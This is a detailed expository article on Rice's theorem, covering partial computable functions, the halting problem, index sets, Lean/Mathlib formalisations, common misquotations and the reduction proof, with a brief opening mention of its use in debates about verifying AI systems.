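# Rice's theorem: statement, proof, hypotheses and use in arguments about verifying AI

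## Programs, partial functions and the halting problem

Rice's theorem is a result in computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies what algorithms can do. Rice (1953), in *Classes of recursively enumerable sets and their decision problems*, proved that no algorithm can take an arbitrary program and always decide correctly whether the function the program computes has a given nontrivial property, meaning a property that some programs have and others lack. In arguments about artificial intelligence, some authors take the theorem to rule out any proof that an AI system is safe, and others maintain that their own systems escape it. The proof uses the undecidability of the halting problem, which is an older result, and a few facts about programs as pieces of text.

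### Programs and the functions they compute

A toy programming language makes these facts concrete. Its programs take natural numbers (0, 1, 2, …) as input, store numbers in variables, and use assignment, arithmetic, `if` and `while`. A program halts when it reaches a `return` line, and the number on that line is its output. The following program is HALF:

```
input x
y := 0
while 2*y ≠ x:
    y := y + 1
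return y
```

On input 10, HALF tries 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 as values of y and returns 5. On input 7, no value of y fits, so the loop runs forever. HALF therefore halves even numbers and gives no output on odd ones. Such a rule is a partial function, which assigns at most one output to each input and may be undefined on some inputs. A partial computable function is a partial function that some program computes.

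The word "partial" allows gaps without requiring them. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Recursive Functions* points out, the partial computable functions include total ones, which have an output for every input. At the other extreme is the nowhere-defined function, which the following program computes:

```
input x
loop forever
```

(`loop forever` is short for a `while` loop whose condition is always true.) Two programs compute the same function when they halt on the same inputs and return the same outputs on those inputs, even if they differ in length, speed or method.

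The choice of programming language makes very little difference to which functions can be computed. Hofstra (2007), in *Recursion Theory*, uses a language with three instructions (add one, subtract one, jump) and shows that its programs compute exactly the functions that logicians had earlier defined by purely mathematical means. Turing machines and several other formalisms yield the same functions. Church's thesis is the claim that these are also exactly the functions a person could calculate by following a fixed mechanical procedure. Nobody can prove the thesis, because the idea of a mechanical procedure is informal, but the agreement among such different formalisms is strong evidence for it.

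### Programs as numbers

A program is a finite text, so it is easy to encode as a number. In *On computable numbers, with an application to the Entscheidungsproblem*, Turing (1936) wrote each machine's instruction table in seven symbols, then replaced the symbols with the digits 1 to 7. This turns a four-line machine that prints 0 and 1 alternately into a 47-digit number. The number that encodes a program is its index. Program e is the program with index e, and φ_e is the function it computes. Some numbers do not encode a valid program. Hofstra's convention is to let those stand for the nowhere-defined function, so that every natural number is an index of a partial function.

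Every function that a program can compute has infinitely many indices, because infinitely many programs compute it and each has its own index. Turing gave a second number, of 58 digits, for his alternating machine by adding a fifth line for a situation that never arises. In the toy language, inserting the line `u := 0`, where u is a variable that the program does not otherwise use, produces a program with a new index that computes the same function. Adding more useless lines produces as many further indices as we like. Logicians call this padding, and it is computable, since a simple program can take any index e and return a larger index for the same function. No finite list can therefore hold all the programs for even one function, so a question about what programs compute can't be answered by looking up their indices in a finite table.

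### The universal interpreter

Once programs are numbered, one program can take another as input. The universal interpreter, `run(e, n)`, takes an index e and a number n and simulates program e on input n. It decodes e into lines of text, then tracks the value of each variable and which line comes next, updating these one step at a time. It returns the same number as the simulated program, or never halts if the simulated program never halts. Turing's paper already contains a machine of this kind.

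A variant, `run_for(e, n, t)`, simulates program e on input n for at most t steps and reports whether e has halted by then, so the variant itself always halts.

The interpreter explains why the theory has to put up with partial functions at all. Consider this program:

```
input x
return run(x, x) + 1
```

The program that computes run(i, i) + 1 on input i has an index, say j. If it halted on input j, its output would be run(j, j) + 1. But run(j, j) is by definition the output of program j on input j, so that output would be one greater than itself. Therefore program j does not halt on input j. It simulates itself on input j, and that simulation starts another, and so on forever.

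In a language where every program halted, this way out would not exist, so the language could not contain its own interpreter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the standard example, the primitive recursive functions. These are roughly the functions that programs can compute if each loop's maximum number of repetitions is fixed before it starts. An algorithm can interpret all of them, but the function it computes is not primitive recursive.

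### Fixing an input into a program's text

Another useful program edits texts without running them. Take a program with two inputs:

```
input x, y
z := x * y
return z + 1
```

To fix the first input at 5, delete x from the input line and assign it the value 5 instead:

```
input y
x := 5
z := x * y
return z + 1
```

The result is a program with one input that behaves as the original does when x is 5. The edit is mechanical, so a program can perform it. Call that program `fix(e, a)`: it takes the index e of a two-input program and a number a, and it returns the index of the edited text. For all e, a and y,

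run(fix(e, a), y) ≃ run(e, a, y),

where ≃ means that both sides are undefined or both are defined and equal. This is the parameter theorem of the logician Stephen Kleene, also known as the s-m-n theorem after his notation for the editing function. It holds for any number of fixed inputs and any number of remaining ones. Mascagni, in *A Universal Program (4)*, proves it in nearly the same way for a language that can only add one to a variable: to fix an input at 5, put five "add one" lines in front of the program.

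`fix` only rewrites text, so it always halts, even when the program it returns would run forever. Later arguments use this fact repeatedly. They would also work with any other coding that has an interpreter and a computable `fix` (an "acceptable numbering").

### Decidable and semi-decidable sets

A set of numbers is decidable if some program halts on every input, returning 1 for members of the set and 0 for everything else. The set of prime numbers is decidable, for example. The definition also covers sets of programs, since programs have indices, and sets of pairs, since a single number can encode a pair. Older texts use "recursive" to mean decidable.

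A problem is decidable if a single procedure correctly answers every instance of it. A problem with only one yes-or-no question is always decidable, because either `return 1` or `return 0` answers it correctly, even if nobody knows which. Every finite set is also decidable, because a program can compare the input with a list of the set's members. Post notes in a footnote to *Recursively enumerable sets of positive integers and their decision problems* (1944) that decidability requires only that such a procedure exist. A finite set is therefore decidable even if nobody can work out what its members are.

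A set is semi-decidable if some program eventually answers yes on every member and never answers yes on a non-member, though it may run forever on non-members. Hofstra's example is the set of formulas of predicate logic that have a proof. A program can generate every possible proof in turn and check whether it proves the given formula. If the formula has a proof, the search will find it. If not, the search runs forever without establishing that no proof exists. Semi-decidable sets are also called "recursively enumerable", an older name that reflects an equivalent definition, which is that some program can list all the members of the set and nothing else.

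Post proved that a set is decidable exactly when both the set and its complement (everything outside it) are semi-decidable. A program that decides the set also semi-decides it, and the same program with its answers swapped semi-decides the complement. For the converse, suppose program p halts with a yes on exactly the members and program q halts with a yes on exactly the non-members. We can decide whether a number n is in the set by running p and q on n, alternating one step of each. Since n is either in the set or outside it, exactly one of them eventually halts with a yes, and n is in the set if that program is p.

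### The halting problem

The halting problem is the problem of deciding whether a program e halts on an input n. Formally, it is the set HALT of all pairs (e, n) for which φ_e(n) is defined.

HALT is undecidable. Suppose, for contradiction, that some program `halts(e, n)` decides it: it always halts, and it returns 1 if program e halts on input n and 0 if not. Then the following program, D, is also a legitimate program of the language:

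```
input x
if halts(x, x) = 1:
    loop forever
return 0
```

D has an index, d. Now run D on the input d.

If D halts on d, then halts(d, d) is 1, so D enters the endless loop and does not halt. If D does not halt on d, then halts(d, d) is 0, so D skips the loop, returns 0 and halts. Both cases lead to a contradiction, so no program decides HALT.

The argument is by diagonalisation, the method Georg Cantor used to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. The table here has a row for each program and a column for each input, and each cell records whether that program halts on that input. D's halting behaviour differs from row 0 in column 0, from row 1 in column 1, and so on down the diagonal. It therefore differs from every row of a table that was supposed to contain every program. Since D only calls `halts` with the same number as both arguments, the proof also shows that a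 smaller set, the set K of programs that halt on their own index, is undecidable.

The proof assumes only that `halts` is a program that always answers and is always right, so a cleverer method would not help. Suppose instead that a tester is never wrong but sometimes runs forever without answering. The same construction gives a program D for that tester, with index d. The tester cannot answer yes about D on input d, because D would then loop and the answer would be wrong. It cannot answer no either, because D would then halt. So it never answers, and D, which needs the answer to continue, never halts. A person who trusts the tester can conclude from this that D does not halt on d, even though the tester never gives that answer. One could add this case to the tester by hand, but the same construction would then give a new program on which the improved tester never answers.

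Textbooks usually credit the undecidability of the halting problem to Turing's 1936 paper, as does the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Hamkins and Nenu (2024), in *Did Turing prove the undecidability of the halting problem?*, found neither the problem nor the self-referential proof in that paper. Turing's machines are meant to run forever, printing the digits of a number. He proved that it is undecidable whether a machine prints infinitely many digits and, from that, whether a machine ever prints a given symbol. The second question amounts to the halting problem, since one can make a program print a special mark just before it halts. Kleene gave the self-referential proof in a 1952 textbook, and Martin Davis introduced the phrase "halting problem" in 1958. Hamkins and Nenu conclude that it is fair to say Turing "essentially" proved the result.

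The theorem itself is not in doubt. *Formalizing computability theory via partial recursive functions* (Carneiro, 2018) gives the construction of the universal function and the proof of undecidability in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step.

HALT is nevertheless semi-decidable, because a procedure can take e and n, call `run(e, n)` and answer yes if it finishes. The complement of HALT, the set of pairs for which the program runs forever, is not semi-decidable. If it were, HALT would be decidable by Post's theorem. So no general method can confirm every case of a program running forever.

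Some programs that never halt are easy to identify. If a program returns to exactly the same state, with the same variable values and the same next line, it will repeat itself forever, and an interpreter that records past states can detect this. Hamkins and Nenu observe that the only difficult cases are programs that run forever without repeating a state. For example, a program might search through 1, 3, 5 and so on for an odd number equal to the sum of its smaller divisors. If no such number exists, the program never halts and never returns to an earlier state, because the number it is checking keeps growing.

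### Reductions

Once one problem is known to be undecidable, reductions can be used to prove that others are too. A reduction from a set A to a set B is a program f that halts on every input, such that x is in A exactly when f(x) is in B. If B were decidable, A would be too, because one could compute f(x) and then apply the procedure for B. So if A is undecidable, B is too.

As an example, take the set of programs that halt on input 0. This looks easier than the halting problem, since the input no longer varies. Start with a program W that has three inputs and makes no use of the last one:

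```
input e, n, y
z := run(e, n)
return 0
```

Given a particular pair, say program 17 and input 4, fix the first two inputs:

```
input y
e := 17
n := 4
z := run(e, n)
return 0
```

If program 17 halts on 4, the new program halts on every input, including 0. If program 17 does not halt on 4, the new program never gets past its fourth line on any input, so it does not halt on 0. The translation from the pair to the new program always finishes, because it only writes a text containing the numbers 17 and 4 and never runs program 17. It is a reduction from HALT to the set of programs that halt on input 0, so that set is undecidable.

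Likewise, if A reduces to B and B is semi-decidable, then A is semi-decidable. The translation above turns every non-halting pair into a program that halts on no input, and every halting pair into one that halts on every input. It is therefore also a reduction from the complement of HALT to the set of programs that never halt. Since the complement of HALT is not semi-decidable, neither is that set. Mascagni obtains the same result from the complement of K by much the same construction.

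The direction of a reduction is easy to get wrong. A reduction to the halting problem shows only that a problem is no harder than the halting problem. For example, HALF, the program introduced at the beginning, halts on n exactly when n is even. If h is its index, mapping n to the pair (h, n) reduces the even numbers to HALT, even though evenness is trivial to decide. Every semi-decidable set reduces to HALT in the same way, with the program that semi-decides it in place of HALF. To prove by reduction that a problem B is undecidable, one has to start from an arbitrary instance of a problem already known to be undecidable and build an instance of B from it.

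## The theorem stated with index sets

Rice's theorem is about the functions that programs compute, but a procedure that tests programs takes an index as input. Every partial computable function has infinitely many indices, so an exact statement of the theorem needs a way to translate between functions and indices.

### Extensional properties and index sets

A property of programs is extensional if any two programs that compute the same function either both have it or both lack it. Halting on input 0 is extensional, because a program halts on 0 exactly when its function is defined at 0. Having fewer than 100 instructions is not extensional, because adding a hundred useless instructions to a short program produces one that computes the same function but has more than 100 instructions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the equivalent term "semantic" for properties that depend only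 on a function's graph, the set of its input-output pairs.

A set S of indices is also called extensional if, whenever φ_d and φ_e are the same function, S contains both d and e or neither.

One can also start from the functions. Let C be a class of partial computable functions, such as the class of those that are defined at 0. The index set of C is the set of all indices of functions in C:

I_C = {e : φ_e ∈ C}.

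If C contains only the squaring function, for example, then I_C contains every program that squares its input, whatever method the program uses.

The index sets are exactly the extensional sets. To show that an index set I_C is extensional, suppose that φ_d and φ_e are the same function. Then C contains φ_d exactly when it contains φ_e, so I_C contains d exactly when it contains e. Conversely, let S be an extensional set, and let C be the class of functions that the programs in S compute. Every index in S is in I_C. If e is in I_C, then φ_e is in C, so some program s in S computes φ_e. Since S is extensional, it also contains e, and so S = I_C.

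That last step fails for sets that are not extensional. If S is the set of programs with fewer than 100 instructions, then C is the class of functions that the programs in S compute. I_C also contains all the longer programs for those functions, so it is larger than S.

A set of indices is nontrivial if at least one index is in it and at least one is outside it. The Stanford Encyclopedia's definition requires that the set differ from the empty set *or* from the set of all indices, but every set meets that condition, so the "or" should be an "and".

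### Three equivalent forms

With these definitions, Rice's theorem has three common forms:

- Class form: let C be a class of partial computable functions. If I_C is decidable, then C is either empty or the class of all partial computable functions.
- Extensional form: every nontrivial extensional set of indices is undecidable.
- Index-set form: the only decidable index sets are the empty set and the set of all indices.

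The Open Logic Project's *Rice's Theorem* starts from the class form, and the Stanford Encyclopedia starts from the extensional form. Tourlakis (2018) gives the index-set form in *Reducibility via the S-m-n Theorem*.

The proof that they are equivalent starts by showing that I_C is trivial exactly when C is trivial. Every function in C has an index, so I_C is empty exactly when C is empty. Every number is an index of some partial computable function, and every such function has an index, so I_C contains all the numbers exactly when C contains all the partial computable functions.

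Now assume the class form, and let S be a decidable extensional set. Since S is extensional, it is the index set of some class C. By the class form, C is empty or contains everything, so S is empty or contains every index. Every decidable extensional set is therefore trivial, which is the extensional form.

Next, assume the extensional form. Every index set is extensional, so a decidable index set must be trivial, meaning either empty or the set of all indices. Both of these sets are decidable, by the programs `return 0` and `return 1` respectively. This gives the index-set form.

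Finally, assume the index-set form, and suppose that I_C is decidable. Then I_C is empty or contains every index, so C is empty or contains every partial computable function. This is the class form, so the forms are equivalent.

Tourlakis uses the theorem to give a second proof that every partial computable function f has infinitely many indices. The set of indices of f is an index set. It is not empty, and it does not contain every index because other partial computable functions exist, so by the theorem it is undecidable. Every finite set is decidable, so this one must be infinite. The proof does not rely on padding programs with useless lines, so it would also work in a language where it was not obvious how to do that.

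### The quantifiers

Written out in full, the theorem is a statement about every possible testing program V. Let C be a class that contains some partial computable functions and lacks others. Then

¬∃V ∀e [V(e) halts, and V(e) = 1 if φ_e ∈ C, and V(e) = 0 if φ_e ∉ C].

Here V ranges over programs and e over all indices. In lecture notes from Trinity College Dublin, the tester must likewise halt with output 1 on every member and output 0 on every non-member. The requirement for non-members is essential, because many nontrivial index sets are semi-decidable.

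Moving the negation inwards gives a version that is often easier to use:

∀V ∃e [V(e) does not halt, or V(e) is the wrong answer].

So each tester runs forever or is wrong on at least one program, and in fact on infinitely many. If V failed on only finitely many programs, one could build a perfect tester by checking a table of the right answers for those programs before running V.

The order of the quantifiers matters because the program e on which V fails depends on V. There is no single program on which every tester fails, since a single yes-or-no question is always decidable.

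Stated positively, the theorem is that any tester that always halts, and does not always give the same answer, depends on something other than the function a program computes, such as the program's length or speed. Suppose V is such a tester. The set of indices for which V answers yes is decidable and is neither empty nor the set of all indices, so by the index-set form it is not an index set. Hence V gives different answers for two programs that compute the same function.

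### Rice's own version

Rice did most of this work in his doctoral thesis at Syracuse University, under Paul Rosenbloom. He submitted the paper to a logic journal in November 1951, and it was transferred to the *Transactions* of the American Mathematical Society, which published it in 1953. In a footnote, Rice credits J. C. E. Dekker's 1950 thesis, also at Syracuse, with an earlier version of the main definitions.

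Rice stated the theorem for classes of recursively enumerable sets (semi-decidable sets, in newer language), while modern textbooks state it for classes of functions. He specified each set as the range of a partial computable function, which is the set of all the function's outputs. The nowhere-defined function has no outputs, so it specifies the empty set.

For a class A of such sets, Rice writes θ_A for the set of all indices n such that the outputs of φ_n form a set in A. This is an index set in the sense above. By his Lemma A, a set of indices is θ_A for some class A exactly when it contains both or neither of any two indices whose programs produce the same set of outputs. This is the equivalence between index sets and extensional sets, with ranges in place of functions. He calls A "completely recursive" if θ_A is decidable. The class of all recursively enumerable sets and the class with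 no members are trivially completely recursive.

Rice's theorem is Corollary B of Theorem 6 in his paper. It states that no nontrivial class is completely recursive. He derives it by showing that if a nontrivial class were completely recursive, both the class and its complement would have to contain the set of all natural numbers. He introduces the corollary as perhaps the paper's most interesting result and the source of its title.

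Corollary B is a little narrower than the modern statement. The program HALF, which halves even numbers and runs forever on odd ones, outputs every natural number, because it returns n on input 2n. The program `return x` also outputs every natural number, so the two programs specify the same set and no class of sets can separate them. But `return x` halts on every input and HALF does not. "Halts on every input" is therefore a property of the function but not of its range, and Corollary B as worded does not apply to it. The class form does apply, and it includes Corollary B as a special case: given a class A of sets, let C be the class of functions whose range is in A.

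After his corollaries, Rice explains informally that if some recursively enumerable sets have a property and others lack it, no effective general method can decide whether a set has the property, given a function that enumerates the set. He goes too far when he adds that no such method can obtain "any information" about the set from the function. By his own Theorem 1, the class of all sets that contain a given number k has a semi-decidable index set. For example, one can test whether 17 is among a program's outputs by running the program on all inputs in parallel, a few steps at a time, and answering yes if 17 ever appears. This method is general, and it gives information about the set whenever 17 appears. Rice's stronger claim is correct only for methods that must always finish with a yes or a no.

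The paper's next sentence is a caveat that later summaries often omit: "Of course there will exist special methods for particular functions." HALF is an example. A few lines of algebra prove that it halts on exactly the even numbers, and the theorem does not rule out that proof. Rice also proved a version for total functions, so the result does not depend on allowing functions that are undefined on some inputs.

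### Which questions the theorem covers

The theorem applies to a property of programs if the property is extensional and nontrivial. Nontriviality is usually quick to check, since it takes only one program that has the property and one that lacks it. The following table covers ten questions about a program e.

| Question | Does the theorem apply? | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Does it halt on input 0? | Yes | HALF does; `loop forever` does not |
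| Does it halt on every input? | Yes | `return 0` does; HALF does not |
| Does it return x² on every input x? | Yes | `return x*x` does; HALF does not |
| Does it return 17 on some input? | Yes | HALF does, on input 34; `return 0` does not |
| Does it halt on only finitely many inputs? | Yes | `loop forever` halts on none; HALF halts on infinitely many |
| Does it compute some partial computable function? | No: trivial | Every program does |
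| Does it decide the halting problem? | No: trivial | No program does |
| Does it have fewer than 100 instructions? | No: not extensional | Decidable by counting |
| Does it halt on input 5 within 1,000 steps? | No: not extensional | Decidable by running it for 1,000 steps |
| Does it halt on its own index? | No: not extensional | Undecidable, but for a different reason |

Halting on input 5 within 1,000 steps is not an extensional property, though it is easy to mistake for one because it concerns what happens when the program runs. `return 0` and a program that counts to 1,000 and then returns 0 compute the same function, but only `return 0` halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps. The step-limited interpreter `run_for` decides this property. Carneiro built an interpreter of this kind in Lean and proved that it is primitive recursive, which is stronger than being computable.

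The set K of programs that halt on their own index is not an index set, as Tourlakis correctly states, although the Stanford Encyclopedia lists it as one. An example elsewhere in the same Encyclopedia entry proves this. By Kleene's recursion theorem, which makes it possible to write programs that use their own index, there is a program n that halts on input n and on no other input. By padding, some other program m computes the same function. Program m does not halt on m, because that function is defined only at n. So K contains n but not m, and K is not extensional. K is still undecidable, but this follows from the diagonal argument, not Rice's theorem.

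The halting problem in its original form, HALT, is a set of pairs of a program and an input, so it isn't an index set. Tourlakis gives a similar example, the set of pairs (x, y) such that program x returns y on some input, and remarks that the theorem does not help with it. The theorem does help indirectly, because fixing y at 17 gives the question in the fourth row of the table, which the theorem covers. A procedure that decided the pairs would also decide that row, so no such procedure exists. The same argument works for HALT with the input fixed at 0.

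### The statement in Lean

Informal statements of the theorem tend to leave some hypotheses to the reader. A proof assistant such as Lean needs all of them. Carneiro's formalisation is now part of Mathlib, the main library of mathematics for Lean. Mathlib's *Computability theory and the halting problem* contains a class form of the theorem called `ComputablePred.rice`. Here it is with a comment on each line:

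```
theorem ComputablePred.rice
  (C : Set (ℕ →. ℕ))        -- C is a class of partial functions
  (h : ComputablePred fun (c : Nat.Partrec.Code) => c.eval ∈ C)
                            -- the index set of C is decidable
  {f g : ℕ →. ℕ}            -- f and g are partial functions
  (hf : Nat.Partrec f)      -- some program computes f
  (hg : Nat.Partrec g)      -- some program computes g
  (fC : f ∈ C) :            -- f is in C
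  g ∈ C                     -- conclusion: g is in C
```

`Nat.Partrec.Code` is the type of programs, which Carneiro builds from eight basic constructions. `c.eval` is the function that program c computes, written φ_c above. `ComputablePred` means that some program outputs the correct yes or no for every input. So if the index set of C is decidable and C contains at least one partial computable function, then C contains all of them. This is the class form, slightly rearranged.

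The theorem is false without the hypotheses `hf` and `hg`, because in Mathlib C can be any class of partial functions, including functions that no program computes. To see why `hg` is needed, let C be the class of all partial computable functions. Its index set contains every program, so it is decidable, but C does not contain any uncomputable function g. For `hf`, let C contain only a single uncomputable function f. No program computes f, so the index set is empty and therefore decidable, but C does not contain any computable g. Carneiro's paper states the theorem for arbitrary partial functions f and g, without `hf` and `hg`. Both conditions are clear enough from the context, and his proof uses them, but they are written out only in the Lean version.

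Mathlib also has a version for sets of programs, `ComputablePred.rice₂`:

```
theorem ComputablePred.rice₂
  (C : Set Nat.Partrec.Code)   -- C is now a set of programs
  (H : ∀ (cf cg : Nat.Partrec.Code),
       cf.eval = cg.eval → (cf ∈ C ↔ cg ∈ C)) :
                               -- C is extensional
  (ComputablePred fun (c : Nat.Partrec.Code) => c ∈ C)
                               -- C is decidable
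  ↔ C = ∅ ∨ C = Set.univ       -- exactly when C is empty or everything
```

This combines the extensional form with the index-set form. Hypothesis `H` is the definition of an extensional set. The conclusion is an "if and only if", so it includes the easy fact that the two trivial sets are decidable.

The theorem assumes a suitable coding of programs as numbers, but this does not appear as a separate hypothesis because Mathlib fixes one coding for the type `Nat.Partrec.Code`. Carneiro illustrates why the coding matters with one that gives even numbers to the Turing machines that halt and odd numbers to those that don't. Under that coding, anyone could "solve" the halting problem by looking at the last digit. It would not be an acceptable numbering, because no program could translate ordinary program texts into it. Rice's theorem holds for every acceptable numbering, which includes any coding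 a programmer would use in practice.

### A common misquotation

People often quote Rice's theorem as "all nontrivial properties of programs are undecidable". That version omits hypothesis `H` from `rice₂` and is false. Having fewer than 100 instructions is a nontrivial property of programs, and a program can decide it by counting the instructions. Containing a `while` loop and having an even index are also nontrivial and decidable. Every decidable set of numbers, apart from the empty set and the set of all numbers, is a counterexample.

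The loose wording appears even in technical work that states the theorem correctly. *On the Semantics of Intensionality and Intensional Recursion* (2017) introduces the theorem as the result that no computer can decide "any non-trivial property of a program" from its code, then correctly states it for the set of indices of a nontrivial set of functions. A short, accurate paraphrase is that every nontrivial property of *the function a program computes* is undecidable.

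Replacing "properties of programs" with "behaviour of programs" is an improvement, but it is still too broad. The Open Logic Project distinguishes programs from functions and lists decidable questions about program texts, such as whether a program has more than 150 symbols. It then summarises the theorem as the claim that no nontrivial question about a program's behaviour is computable. But a program's behaviour ordinarily includes its running time and memory use, and some questions about these are decidable, such as whether a program halts on input 5 within 1,000 steps.

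Another misquotation gets the kind of property right but omits the requirement that the tester be correct for every program. The course notes *Rice's theorem* describe the theorem as showing that it is impossible to make a static analyser, a tool that looks for errors in source code without running it. Yet programmers use static analysers every day. The notes go on to explain that decidability requires a perfect analyser, while real ones miss some errors or report errors that are not there. In terms of the quantifiers, such an analyser is a V that fails for some e, and the theorem leaves open how often it fails on the programs that people actually write.

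## The proof by reduction from the halting problem

The standard proof of Rice's theorem turns a verifier for a nontrivial extensional property into a procedure that decides the halting problem. Since no such procedure exists, no such verifier exists either.

Take the property of computing the squaring function. Suppose a program V always halts, returning 1 if the program it receives returns x² on every input x, and 0 if not. To find out whether program 17 halts on input 4, write the following program, t:

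```
input x
z := run(17, 4)
return x*x
```

On any input x, t first simulates program 17 on input 4 and ignores the result. If the simulation finishes, t returns x², so t computes the squaring function. If the simulation runs forever, t doesn't halt on any input. So V(t) is 1 exactly when program 17 halts on input 4.

The procedure writes the text of t, which is three lines containing the numbers 17 and 4, and passes it to V. It does not need to run t, which might never halt. V may simulate t for a while or analyse it in some other way. The proof assumes only that V always halts with the right answer.

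A verifier for squaring would therefore have to settle questions that have nothing to do with squares. Vassar College's *The Limits of Computation* (2026) gives a similar example about voting machines, which are programs that read a string of votes for r or d and report whether r won. One such program sets n to the number of votes, then repeatedly replaces n with n/2 if n is even and 3n + 1 if n is odd, until n reaches 1. Then it counts the votes correctly. This program is a correct voting machine exactly if the loop ends for every starting number, and the Collatz conjecture says that it does. A general checker of voting machines would have to settle that conjecture to decide whether this program is correct.

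### The general argument

The same construction works for every nontrivial extensional property that the nowhere-defined function lacks. Let S be the set of programs with the property.

1. Suppose that V decides S. It halts on every index, returning 1 for members of S and 0 for non-members.
2. Assume that the nowhere-defined function lacks the property, so `loop forever` is not in S.
3. Since S is nontrivial, it has at least one member. Choose one and call it b.
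4. Given any program e and input w, write the program t, with the numbers e, w and b filled in:

```
input x
z := run(e, w)
return run(b, x)
```

5. If e halts on w, then t gives the same result as b on every x, so t and b compute the same function. Since b is in S and S is extensional, t is in S.
6. If e does not halt on w, then t halts on no input, so t and `loop forever` compute the same function. Since `loop forever` is not in S and S is extensional, t is not in S.
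7. So V(t) = 1 exactly when e halts on w. The following program would then decide HALT, which is impossible:

```
input e, w
t := build(e, w)
return V(t)
```

The program `build` writes t. It starts from a template that takes e and w as extra inputs and hard-codes their values in the text, as the s-m-n theorem allows, so `build` always halts.

The University of Illinois' *Undecidability* (2016) warns that it is very easy to lose track of which program is which in such proofs, and recommends giving each one a name. This proof has five programs besides `build`: V, b, e, t and the halting decider in line 7. The decider calls `build` and V, and handles b, e and t only as text.

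Line 7 requires V to be correct only on programs of the form t. For squaring, these programs differ only in two numbers, and each either squares its input or never halts. So even within this narrow family, no verifier can correctly decide which programs square their input.

### When the nowhere-defined function has the property

Now let the property be "never outputs the forbidden value 13". It is extensional, and it is nontrivial because `return 0` has it and `return 13` does not. The nowhere-defined function has no outputs, so it never outputs 13, and line 2 is therefore false for this property.

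Suppose we overlook this and follow the recipe anyway. We choose a program with the property, such as `return 0`, and write:

```
input x
z := run(17, 4)
return 0
```

This program never outputs 13, because it always returns 0 if program 17 halts on 4 and never returns anything otherwise. A perfect verifier would return 1 in both cases, so we would learn nothing about program 17. The argument fails at line 6, and without that line it is no evidence that the property is undecidable.

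The remedy is to put a program that *lacks* the property after the simulation:

```
input x
z := run(17, 4)
return 13
```

This program outputs 13 if program 17 halts on 4, and outputs nothing otherwise. A verifier for "never outputs 13" would return 0 exactly when program 17 halts on 4. Swapping the verifier's two answers would decide the halting problem, so this property is undecidable too.

The same remedy works for any nontrivial extensional set S that contains `loop forever`. The complement of S is also nontrivial and extensional, and it does not contain `loop forever`, so it is undecidable by the seven lines above. If a program decided S, swapping its answers would decide the complement, so S is undecidable too.

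Many textbooks cover this step with the phrase "without loss of generality". Trevisan (2015), in *Notes on Rice's Theorem*, explains that if the class contains the empty language, the argument should be applied to the complement of the class. The University of Washington's *Rice's Theorem about Undecidability* treats the two cases separately. In its setting, some strings do not encode any machine, so the complement of a set of machines contains these strings as well as the machines that lack the property. The proof therefore adds a check that replaces each invalid string with a machine that rejects everything. This check is unnecessary when every number is an index.

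The proof needs the case split because no program t can, in general, behave as an arbitrary b with the property if e halts on w and as an arbitrary c without it if e does not. To start behaving as c, t would have to determine that e will never halt, and waiting does not establish that. But t can wait for e and produce nothing in the meantime, so the proof uses the nowhere-defined function as one of its two functions.

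The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy obscures this point in its construction. It defines a function by cases, according to whether a program halts on its own index, and infers from the definition by cases that the function is partial computable. A definition by cases on an undecidable question does not usually give a computable function. This one does because the function is undefined in the non-halting case, where the program computing it never finishes the simulation.

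### Which half of the halting problem reduces to the property

Lecture slides from Harvey Mudd College's *Computability and Uncomputability* note that Rice's theorem does not establish whether a property is semi-decidable. That is true of the theorem's statement, but the proof gives some information about semi-decidability, which differs between the two cases.

If the nowhere-defined function has the property, then t has the property exactly when e does not halt on w. So `build` reduces the complement of HALT to the property. The complement of HALT is not semi-decidable, so neither is the property. No procedure can therefore eventually confirm exactly the programs that never output 13, even if it may run forever on all the others. Rice proved the general result for classes of sets in his Corollary C, which states that no nontrivial class with a semi-decidable index set contains the empty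 set.

If the nowhere-defined function lacks the property, `build` reduces HALT itself to the property. HALT is semi-decidable, so this leaves open whether the property is. "Outputs 13 on some input" is semi-decidable, by the parallel search already described for the value 17. "Computes the squaring function" is not, but to show this we need another reduction:

```
input x
if run_for(17, 4, x) reports a halt:
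    loop forever
return x*x
```

On input x, this program simulates program 17 on input 4 for x steps, then returns x² if program 17 has not halted and runs forever if it has. If program 17 never halts on 4, this program returns x² for every x. If program 17 halts after 1,000 steps, this program squares the numbers up to 999 but is undefined from 1,000 onwards. It therefore computes the squaring function exactly when program 17 does not halt on 4. So the complement of HALT reduces to the set of squaring programs, just as HALT does, and neither that set nor its complement is semi-decidable.

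By contrast, HALT does not reduce to "never outputs 13". Any such reduction would also reduce the complement of HALT to "outputs 13 on some input". That property is semi-decidable, so the complement of HALT would be too, which is false.

The Stanford Encyclopedia says that the proof of Rice's theorem reduces K, the set of programs that halt on their own index, to *any* nontrivial index set. The set of programs that never output 13 is a counterexample. HALT does not reduce to it, so K does not either, because K and HALT reduce to each other. The mistake comes from passing to the complement "without loss of generality". This step is harmless when proving undecidability, because a set and its complement are either both decidable or both undecidable, but it changes what a reduction shows, because it exchanges K with its complement. The lecture notes *Recursion Theory* state the result correctly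 as the Index Set Theorem, which says that for every nontrivial index set, K reduces either to the set or to its complement. These reductions are also one-to-one, meaning that they never send two different instances to the same program.

*Rice Theorems for D.R.E. Sets* gives the same sharper form of the theorem, with a corollary about semi-decidable index sets. If such a set is nontrivial, the complement of K cannot reduce to it, so K must. Every semi-decidable set also reduces to K, so deciding whether a program outputs 13 on some input, or whether it halts on input 0, is exactly as hard as the halting problem.

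### Larger and smaller functions

The nowhere-defined function is convenient in these proofs because every other partial function extends it. A program can give no outputs until it finds that e halts on w and then begin giving them, but it cannot retract an output it has already given.

The construction therefore works for any two programs b and c such that φ_c extends φ_b, meaning that φ_c agrees with φ_b wherever φ_b is defined and may be defined elsewhere too. On input x, t alternates between running b on x and running e on w. If b halts first, t returns b's output. If e halts first, t runs c on x. Since φ_c agrees with φ_b wherever both are defined, t computes φ_c if e halts on w and φ_b if it does not. If c has the property and b lacks it, this reduces HALT to the property. If b has the property and c lacks it, this reduces the complement of HALT to the property, so the property is not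 semi-decidable.

For example, let b halt only on input 0 and let c halt on every input. "Halts on exactly one input" holds for b but not for c, so it is not semi-decidable, even though the nowhere-defined function does not have the property. The University of Illinois notes prove the corresponding lemma for the set of strings that a machine accepts. According to the University of Washington notes, one could also split the proof of Rice's theorem by whether the language of all strings, rather than the empty language, has the property. In that version, the machine first accepts a smaller language, then switches to accepting every string if the simulation succeeds.

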